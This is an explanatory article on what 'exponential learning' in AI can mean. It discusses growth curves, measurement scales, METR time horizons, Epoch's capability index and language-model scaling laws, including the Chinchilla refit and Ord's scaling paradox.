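# Exponential learning in AI: whether capability gains can compound, and what that would require

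## What does "exponential learning" mean?

"Exponential learning" is a popular name for the idea that the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems multiply by a roughly constant factor each year, rather than growing by a roughly constant amount. This matters for forecasting and policy because a quantity that doubles on a fixed schedule stays small for a long time and then becomes very large within a few doublings. Depending on who uses it, the phrase may refer to how a single model learns from its data, the improvement from last year's models to this year's, the growth in chips and money behind both, or a future in which AI systems speed up their own development.

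Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, uses "the exponential" as a noun throughout his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that AI's scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power) "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as computing power grows. In October 2025, Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* described the AI boom as a series of bets on ever-steepening curves in the technology, in demand for it, and in the supply of chips, power and data. The newsletter writer Ethan Mollick (2026) used the word in the title of *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, and an earlier piece in the same newsletter, *The twilight of the chatbots*, claims that several measures of AI's ability to do real work are rising "at a better than exponential rate".

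In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extrapolate to AI systems "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" by 2030. The figure is based on data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, about how difficult a task a model can complete with an 80% chance of success. Difficulty here means the time a human expert would need, and it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A 5000-fold increase takes a little over twelve doublings, or about seven years at that rate, which matches the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 by OpenAI to 2030. "5000 times more capable" therefore means able to finish tasks that take a person 5000 times as long. O'Neill and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

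### Exponential growth and its neighbours

A quantity y grows exponentially when its rate of growth is proportional to its present size:

dy/dt = ky, with k a constant greater than zero.

The solution is y = y₀e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k, and is the same everywhere on the curve. This constant doubling time is the practical test for exponential growth, since many other curves also rise, and several get steeper as they do. The table shows five curves over ten periods, each starting at 1.

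| Curve | Formula used here | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 4 | Period 6 | Period 8 | Period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Power law | (1 + t)^2 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 49 | 81 | 121 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−t)) | 2.0 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 72.1 | 91.2 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Superexponential | 2^(t + t²/10) | 2.1 | 5.3 | 48.5 | 776 | 21,619 | 1,048,576 |

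In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor (here, doubling 1 + t quadruples y). This one stays ahead of the exponential until period 5 and then falls behind permanently, because its percentage growth keeps shrinking, from 300% in the first period to 21% in the tenth. It also goes up faster every period, so it meets Axios's definition of exponential ("number keeps going up faster") without being exponential. Superexponential growth, which is what "better than exponential" ought to mean, has a doubling time that keeps shrinking (in the table, from one period at the start to a third of a period at the end).

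The logistic curve causes the most trouble in practice because it looks exponential at first. Its equation is dy/dt = ky(1 − y/K), where K is a ceiling. While y is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At period 2, for example, the logistic curve is at 3.9 and the exponential is at 4. The logistic curve is steepest at half the ceiling, then flattens. Axios points out that every real exponential has flattened eventually, including Moore's Law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip), and that the open question for AI is how many doublings come first.

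Data may not settle that question in advance. METR fitted an exponential to its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the 15 leading models from the same data. They found that the curve had stopped steepening on 6 June 2025, before they wrote the paper. It was also closer to the points, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. That comparison favours the logistic curve, because they chose it to minimise this error while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, and they say the two fits are not directly comparable. They also call continued exponential growth plausible. The newest model in their data dates from November 2025, so later releases can test both curves.

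Exponential growth can be slow. Savings that grow by 1% a year grow exponentially, but take about 70 years to double. Linear growth can also stay ahead for a while. A quantity that grows by 1,000 per period exceeds the exponential in the table for thirteen periods.

The other confusion is with an exponential approach to a limit, and it does more damage, because here the mathematics really does contain an exponential. Suppose a learner's error halves at each step: 64%, 32%, 16%, 8%, 4%. The error follows an exponential formula, but the improvements are 32 points, then 16, then 8, then 4. Progress slows at every step. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, gives the general form as

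x(t) = x∞ + (x₀ − x∞)e^(−γt),

where x is the error, x₀ its starting value, x∞ the level at which it settles and γ the rate of learning. He also gives a simple mechanism that produces it. Take a learner that meets one of 100 equally common situations at each trial, and masters each situation the first time it comes up. After 100 trials it has mastered about 63 of them, and after 100 more about 87, because a growing share of the trials goes to situations it already knows.

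### Some machine-learning vocabulary

*Learning (artificial Intelligence)*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, defines learning as getting better at a task through data or experience, without a programmer writing out the rules. In most current systems, the part that improves is a neural network, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. According to Novikov, current networks have between a million and a trillion weights.

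Training adjusts a model's weights on example data to reduce a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task, and it ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Benchmark scores need not track the loss. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a given result takes because methods have improved. If a new method reaches last year's result with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled.

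### Is there a technical definition?

No settled one, at least for what Amodei or Axios describe. Several technical literatures do use similar words, for other things.

The nearest technical meaning comes from learning theory, the mathematical study of how many examples a learner needs. In *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020), Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues consider yes/no classification problems where the learner is given a class of candidate rules, some of which have error arbitrarily close to zero on the data source. The class is learnable at an exponential rate if a single algorithm, for every such source, gets its expected error below C·e^(−cn) after n examples, where the constants C and c may depend on the source.

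Any finite list of candidate rules meets this condition. If the least bad of the wrong rules errs on a share ε of cases, the chance that a given wrong rule survives n examples without a mistake is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Bousquet and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, a class of rules has one of only three best possible rates: exponential, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. In *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Hanneke and Xu (2024) find a fourth possible rate, log(n)/n, for the common method of picking whichever rule does best on the training examples. These are exact results about idealised classifiers and don't describe language models. "Exponential" here is the rate at which error disappears, so it is a case of the slowing approach to a limit.

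Game theorists also use "exponential learning" for a way of choosing strategies. In *The emergence of rational behavior in the presence of stochastic perturbations* (Mertikopoulos and Moustakas, 2009), each player in a repeated game keeps a running score for every strategy and plays each one with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. With two strategies that score 3 and 1, the player picks the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time. "Exponential" here describes the formula for choosing, and nothing in that formula makes players improve at an ever-faster pace.

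"Exponential learning" has no standard definition, so a speaker has to say which quantity is exponential and as a function of what. Novikov writes that calling a learning curve exponential, or a power law, is meaningful "only with the argument explicitly specified", where the argument is the quantity on the horizontal axis. He distinguishes curves over the number of training examples, the number of training steps, and resources such as model size and compute. Popular claims usually add another argument, calendar time.

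Amodei's sentence about scaling laws shows why the rule is useful. The sentence describes capability as a function of computing power. Taken literally, it would mean that each fixed addition of compute multiplies capability by the same factor. The scaling laws that Novikov sets out are power laws for loss, in which *multiplying* compute by a fixed factor shrinks the removable part of the loss by a fixed factor. Getting from these laws to capability that grows exponentially over the years requires exponential growth in compute and some way to convert loss into capability. Amodei may mean his sentence as shorthand for all of that, but the conversion is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

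### Four senses of the claim

1. **A model's error falls exponentially as it trains.** The quantity is loss or error rate, and the argument is training steps or examples. If the claim is true, every equal stretch of training removes the same percentage of the error that can still go. Learning theory supplies an exact definition for this sense, and what it describes is progress that slows.

2. **Successive AI systems gain capability exponentially over the years.** The quantity is some measure of what models can do, and the argument is the release date. O'Neill and colleagues make this claim, and so does *The twilight of the chatbots* in a stronger form. "Learning" is a loose word for it, since each new model is usually a new product, and none of them has to go on learning for the series to improve.

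3. **The inputs to AI grow exponentially.** Inputs are such things as compute, money and data. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), the compute for training AI models grew on average by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. O'Neill and colleagues give a doubling every five to six months for leading models over the same years, which comes to nearly the same thing.

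4. **What is learned speeds up further learning.** This is compounding: a gain raises the rate at which later gains arrive. The best-known version is recursive self-improvement, which Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, summarises as the theory that each generation of AI could build a better successor, faster than the last one did. (He doubts that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.) Another version relies on copying. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a chatbot that "could learn exponentially just by making exponential copies of itself" and pools what the copies find out, then objects that the copies would need a lot of resources and would still have to wait for experiments in the real world. A third version relies on memory that lasts from one task to the next.

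Sense 4 is a claim about the cause of growth, while the other senses are claims about the shape of a curve. The equation dy/dt = ky can obscure this difference because it looks like a description of something that feeds on itself. That description fits a colony of bacteria, where the existing bacteria produce the next ones. But training compute could follow the same curve simply because companies buy more chips every year with investors' money. An exponential trend therefore doesn't prove that gains are compounding. Compounding doesn't guarantee an exponential trend either, since the feedback may be too weak to keep growth at a constant percentage, or strong enough to make that percentage rise.

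Exponential growth in inputs (sense 3) does not imply exponential growth in the other senses, though this is the easiest mistake to make. In a hypothetical case, a company trains one model a year and quadruples the training compute each time, so after five years it uses 1,024 times as much as at the start. Each quadrupling adds ten points to the percentage of test questions the model answers correctly, so the yearly scores are 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Inputs have grown exponentially, but capability, as this test measures it, has grown linearly. Sense 2 is therefore false here, although the same scores might trace a different curve on another scale.

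Now suppose the same relation between compute and score holds within each training run. To cut the error from 80% to 70%, a run must quadruple the total compute it has used so far, and to cut it from 70% to 60%, it must quadruple that total again. If the error fell exponentially, it would shrink by the same percentage with each equal addition of compute, so sense 1 is false as well. Sense 4 is also false if no model helps build or pay for the next, because then there is no compounding.

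Some sceptics think real language models behave rather like this. *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress*, a short polemic on Victor Lagerkvist's website, argues that a vast increase in training data brings a relatively modest improvement, so the relation looks logarithmic. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* likewise claims that models need exponentially more data for linear gains. Neither piece fits its own curve to data. The polemic also argues that improvement can't be exponential, because then a single new text in the training data would make a model significantly better. This argument fails because an exponential with a small enough k can be arbitrarily flat at the start, but the point about needing more data for modest gains doesn't depend on it.

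## On what scale could a gain in capability be called exponential?

Whether capability grows exponentially across successive AI systems can depend on the scale used to measure it. The hypothetical company at the end of the last section had yearly test scores of 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. If it instead reported 2 raised to the power of one-tenth of each score, the same six models would get 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. The company could then announce that capability doubles every year, even though each model's test answers would be unchanged.

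Any measure that always rises can be made linear or exponential in time by a monotone change of scale, meaning one that keeps all values in the same order. If a measure y always rises, it takes each value at only one date, so a function g can turn each value back into its date. On the scale g(y), the history of y is a straight line, because g(y(t)) = t. On the scale 2^g(y), it is an exponential that doubles every period. Both scales rank the models identically, so the claim that capability grows exponentially is neither true nor false until someone fixes the scale.

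### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length or money, also has a true zero, and it is the only one of the three on which "twice as much" stays true when the units change.

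"Twice as capable" therefore needs a ratio scale. Exponential growth in the strict sense needs one too, because a constant percentage gain must be a percentage of an amount measured from zero. An interval scale supports a weaker claim. It can show that each year's gain is bigger than the last, or even that the gains double, because moving the zero or changing the unit doesn't change the ratio of two gains. An ordinal scale can show only that newer models are better.

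A benchmark percentage is a ratio scale for the number of correct answers, but a poor one for ability. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4.

A percentage also stops at 100, so a score on a fixed benchmark can't grow exponentially for long. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply to some of Mollick's charts, cites GDPval, a test that compares AI models' work with that of human experts. Mollick's exponential curve for GDPval doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026, so it would pass 100% around 21 April. The post concludes that the charts are evidence of logistic, slowing improvement in AI. This is right about the scores, but scores on a test with a ceiling will flatten even if the models' ability doesn't.

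### How Epoch AI builds its index

No single benchmark covers a long stretch of history, because models soon reach its ceiling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

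score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α a slope that controls how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model scores 50% when C equals D. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 ECI points to climb from 20% to 80%. WeirdML has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, and there the same climb takes about 35 points.

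The formula shows how a score can flatten while ability rises steadily. On ARC-AGI, models with ECI scores of 140 and 150 should get 25% and 72%. Models at 160 and 170 should get about 96% and 99%. Each step is ten ECI points, but the first adds 47 percentage points and the last adds about four.

A computer estimates every C, D and α together from the available scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the benchmarks share enough models to place the easy and hard ones on the same scale. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute.

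The scores don't determine the zero or the unit of the capability scale. Adding 100 to every C and every D leaves the differences the same, and doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves the products the same. Neither change affects the predictions, so researchers have to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts GPT-4 at 125.8. GPT-5 is 66% above GPT-4 on the older scale and 19% above it on the newer one, but neither percentage is informative about the models, because both depend on the choice of zero. In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves".

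Epoch AI does claim equal intervals: in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. But this depends on which quantity in the formula gets the name "capability". Write A for e^C and E for e^D, and the same formula becomes

score = A^α / (A^α + E^α).

It predicts the same scores. But A grows exponentially whenever C grows linearly, and no benchmark result could show that either is the real capability.

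### How METR builds the time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that range from picking the shell script out of four file names (3 seconds) to making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours). METR pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' completion times. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n values, so one very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. Where METR has no usable human time, a researcher estimates one.

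Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Next comes a logistic fit of success against the logarithm of task length. In the notation of METR (2026), with σ for the logistic function,

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), which is the same as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, and β the steepness of the curve. The remaining number, h, is the 50% time horizon, because p is exactly one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with h of two hours and β of 0.86 would have an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, and would succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks.

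This is the second form of the ECI formula, with h in place of A and t in place of E. Lewis makes the same connection, noting that the horizon comes from an item response model in which the ability score is log h. METR, however, measures difficulty in time instead of inferring it from AI scores, which gives the horizon a true zero and a unit. METR also publishes h, while Epoch AI publishes the counterpart of log h, and this accounts for most of the visual difference between their two famous graphs.

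The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long an AI system can run, and it averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The estimated horizon also depends on the fitting method. When METR fitted other reasonable curves to the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. METR also altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's results, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

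### One history on two axes

Three OpenAI models show what the choice of axis does. The horizons come from the table that METR (2026) published in January.

| | GPT-4 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2023 | April 2025 | August 2025 |
| ECI | 125.8 | 147.1 | 150.0 |
| 50% time horizon, minutes | 3.5 | 121 | 214 |
| Horizon as a power of 2 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 7.7 |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the horizon grew 61-fold, which is 5.9 doublings, while the ECI rose by 24.2 points. That makes about 4.1 points per doubling, or

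horizon ≈ 3.5 × 2^((ECI − 125.8)/4.1) minutes.

For o3, which played no part in setting those numbers, the formula gives 128 minutes against METR's 121.

The ECI rose by about 0.85 points a month from GPT-4 to o3 and 0.78 a month from o3 to GPT-5, which is close to a straight line. The horizon rose by about 5 minutes a month in the first period and 25 in the second. The same progress therefore looks steady on the ECI but sharply accelerating when measured in minutes.

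A wider comparison supports the conversion. Ho and colleagues found that e^(3.69C − 4.58) predicts the horizon in minutes fairly well (R² = 0.85), where C is capability on their scale. Comparing GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the two scales gives about 4.3 ECI points per doubling of the horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, it put the figure at roughly five. The difference may come from METR's task list. METR's previous table, based on fewer tasks, put the three models at 5.4, 94 and 138 minutes, which gives 5.2 points per doubling. The conversion rate therefore changed by about a fifth without any change in the models. Sampling error also matters, since METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes.

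### Does capability have a correct axis?

Lewis argues that every available measure is related to capability by an unknown and possibly nonlinear function, so the measures can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. The ECI's equal steps come from modelling assumptions. The time horizon is measured in hours, but if it were proportional to capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (from about five hours to twelve) would be a bigger advance than everything that led up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible, and suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty for that person. The logarithm of the horizon would then be closer to what people mean by ability.

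This is a good argument against treating the horizon as a measure of capability in general, but it doesn't count against the growth of the horizon itself. Any quantity that more than doubles adds more than its previous total. That wouldn't seem absurd for a company's revenue, because revenue is just an amount of money.

One can therefore reply that the right unit depends on the question. An employer who wants to know how long a job she can hand over should count human hours. An investor should count dollars, and the operator of a system that must not fail should count errors. All of these units have a true zero, so "exponential" has a definite meaning for each. According to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, human time also has the advantage that any task can be placed on the scale. Lewis partly accepts this reply, since he considers economic measures the least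 bad.

I think the reply works, but it replaces the single claim people wanted with several separate ones, and evidence for one may not support another. For instance, ranking tasks by hours can give a different order of difficulty than ranking them by dollars. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs with real payouts, although one might expect better-paid jobs to be longer and harder. METR (2026) reports having no explanation for this.

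The horizon in hours also depends on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision than for software tasks. Naam used the five-point rule to estimate an 80% horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, but OpenAI's models managed only about 15 minutes on the company's own research tasks. Such a gap doesn't by itself rule out exponential growth, because dividing an exponential by 16 leaves its doubling time unchanged. The trend would differ only if that ratio changed over time.

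Where failure has serious consequences, errors are the natural unit of capability, but current measurements don't extend to very low error rates. Epoch AI notes that a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability shrinks to about 15 minutes at 80% and, by naive extrapolation, to under a minute at 99%. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length.

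The choice of reliability standard can also change the shape of the curve. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* accepts that horizons at a fixed reliability probably grow exponentially, but argues that a horizon set by comparison with human performance would grow hyperbolically, reaching infinity at a finite date.

### Does a two-hour task take twice the ability of a one-hour task?

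Whether a gain in capability is exponential depends on how capability is measured. Suppose a task consists of one-hour stages, a system must get through every stage to succeed, and its horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. A system with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of getting through each stage. That chance is 71% for a two-hour horizon, 84% for four hours and 92% for eight. Each doubling of the horizon doubles the average time between fatal errors, so capability doubles by that measure. But the success rate on one-hour tasks rises by 21 percentage points with the first doubling, 13 with the second and 8 with the third.

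The measured results are also evidence against the idea that a task twice as long is twice as difficult. Kwa and colleagues found that the average success rate across models falls by a roughly constant amount each time task length grows by a fixed factor. Going from one hour to two lowers the success rate about as much as going from one minute to two. If success rates are the guide to difficulty, each doubling of length adds a fixed amount of difficulty.

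A task's length also depends on who is timed. When METR gave contractors issues from its own codebase, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a ten-minute fix for a maintainer could take a contractor one to three hours. If the ratio were the same for every task, the doubling time would not change, but the ratio can vary with task length. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of software tasks, the time estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code, and they understate how long METR's contractors need for the easiest tasks. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of around 70 days from those estimates, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks, and they suspect the time estimates are part of the reason for the difference.

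A long task also differs from a series of short ones. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such work depends heavily on noticing and correcting mistakes. A further objection, then, is that once a system can recover from its own errors, its horizon may lengthen greatly with little gain in underlying skill.

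If a system makes a mistake at 10% of steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing without recovery drops to one half after about 7 steps. If it catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, the chance reaches one half at 69 steps, and if it repairs 99%, at 693. Raising the repair rate from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies the horizon by ten, although the system still makes mistakes at the same rate.

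Some evidence suggests that recovery from errors has contributed to real gains. Kwa and colleagues examined failed attempts by two OpenAI models and found that a version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating failed actions in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. The comparison isn't clean, because the o1 failures came from harder tasks. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* adds that once longer runs improve answers, growing horizons might mainly reflect how long people let the models run. METR checks that each model had a large enough budget, but this doesn't show whether a gain came from a bigger budget or from better use of it.

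Recovery is a useful skill, and an employer who wants a finished program may not care how many mistakes the system repaired along the way. The objection is therefore weak when the horizon is used to measure what work one can hand over, but much stronger when it is used to measure skill per step. In the example above, a system that repaired every mistake would have an infinite horizon even though it still got 10% of its steps wrong at the first attempt. Kwa and colleagues note that a future artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon too. If so, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential, even if the skills behind it improve at a steady pace.

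## Does a model learn exponentially during training?

In the first of the four senses, a model learns exponentially if each equal stretch of training removes the same percentage of the remaining removable loss. Language models don't learn this way. Scaling laws show that their loss falls along a power law, so each halving of the removable loss takes several times as much training as the previous one.

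### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was a co-author. When only one resource was scarce, the loss followed a power law in that resource:

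L ∝ N^(−0.076), L ∝ D^(−0.095), L ∝ C^(−0.050).

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the training compute, spent as efficiently as possible. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, a 5% reduction. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of bending, though Kaplan and colleagues expected the loss to flatten before it reached zero.

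They also fitted a formula to single training runs. After a short initial phase, the loss of a model with N parameters after S steps (updates to the weights) was close to

L = (N_c/N)^0.076 + (S_c/S)^0.76,

where N_c and S_c are constants and S includes an adjustment for batch size. N stays the same during a run, so only the second term can shrink. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.76), or about 2.5, times as many steps. A run that has completed 10,000 steps therefore needs about 15,000 more to halve the term, then 37,000 more to halve it again, then 92,000 more. If the term fell exponentially, every halving would take 15,000 steps.

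### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and described the final loss as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It should equal the entropy of natural text, which is unpredictable because most sentences could continue in more than one way. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

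The two groups disagreed about how to use additional compute. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have multiplied both by about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the earlier group's learning-rate schedule, which sets how the updates shrink during a run. The earlier group used the same schedule for every model, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as the older Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

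But the published constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots in one of Hoffmann's charts and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
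| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

Hoffmann's group confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The old constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. The new constants imply about 20, which agrees with the group's two other methods. B remains very uncertain, but the exponents, which determine how fast the loss falls, have small standard errors.

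Recent work has kept the power laws and changed how they combine. In Hoffmann's formula, the benefit of more data doesn't depend on the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it does, and that the old formula errs most for small models with very much data and large models with very little. They raise the sum of the two removable terms to a power k:

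L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k.

With k = 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. On their own training runs, letting k vary cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% for predictions far outside the fitted range. On a larger public set of runs, it cut that error only from 2.5% to 2.3%. Predictions nearer the fitted range improved on both sets.

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in their position paper, *Neural Scaling Universality*, that better designs and better data change the coefficients for current language models (A and B in Hoffmann's formula) but leave the exponents the same. They propose that the removable loss falls as the one-third power of data, the one-third power of model size and the one-sixth power of compute. Older families of models fit this pattern well, but Liu and Gore present it as a hypothesis.

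The pattern doesn't extend to every kind of data. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fits Hoffmann's formula to biological data and gets a data exponent of 0.57, so halving the data term takes about 3.4 times as many cells. *Predict before you train* (2026) gets a data exponent of 0.059 for a model of particle collisions, so the same halving would take over 100,000 times as much data. The second exponent is less certain, because the fit can offset a change in the exponent with a change in the floor E. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats scaling laws as local empirical models rather than universal theorems.

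### What a given improvement costs

With Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2^20). Equal cuts in loss also require larger multiples of compute as the loss falls. Lowering the loss from 6 to 5 takes 38 times the compute, going from 5 to 4 multiplies that by 87, and going from 4 to 3 multiplies it again by 315.

To make the loss fall by the same percentage every year, a developer must therefore multiply compute by the same factor every year. This reverses the popular claim, since exponential growth in compute only keeps the improvement steady. Even exponential growth in compute isn't enough to make the loss fall by the same *amount* every year.

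Kaplan's formula has no floor, so it would allow the loss to keep halving. According to Hoffmann's formula with the new constants, Chinchilla's loss should be about 1.97, and 1.82 of that is E, so no amount of compute could halve it. The table shows the formula's predictions as parameters and tokens both grow tenfold from one column to the next. The later columns are far outside the range of the data and only illustrate the arithmetic.

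| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | 1.974 | 1.886 | 1.848 | 1.831 |
| Removable part | 0.157 | 0.069 | 0.030 | 0.013 |

The removable part of the loss falls by a little more than half with every hundredfold increase in compute. When compute is split optimally, its exponent is ab/(a + b), or about 0.18, so halving it takes about 49 times the compute. Liu and Gore's exponent of one-sixth gives 64 times. These figures are much smaller than a million because they leave out the floor, which doesn't shrink and so makes the total loss look almost insensitive to compute. The removable part still follows a power law, so each halving takes 49 or 64 times as much compute as the one before.

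### The Scaling Paradox

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford draws a pessimistic conclusion from this arithmetic in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). If accuracy means the reciprocal of the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it requires grow that steeply. Ord notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3, and that in most fields an improvement that needed 70 times the resources would count as a sign of failure. In his view, better algorithms reduce the compute needed but don't change the exponent, so the next improvement still requires the same multiple of compute. The paradox is that AI progress has nonetheless been impressive, which Ord attributes to developers having ample room to increase spending and to possible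 benefits large enough to justify it.

The usual reply is that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in useful ability. For example, the re-estimated formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of 1.3%. Yet Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and Hoffmann and colleagues describe this score as more than a 7% improvement on Gopher.

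This can happen because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. Suppose one token in a hundred determines whether an answer is right, such as the digit that completes a sum. If the model's chance of predicting such tokens correctly rises from 10% to 90%, the loss on them falls from 2.30 to 0.11. The average over all tokens falls by only 0.022, or about 1% of Chinchilla's loss, even though the model has gone from getting most sums wrong to getting most of them right.

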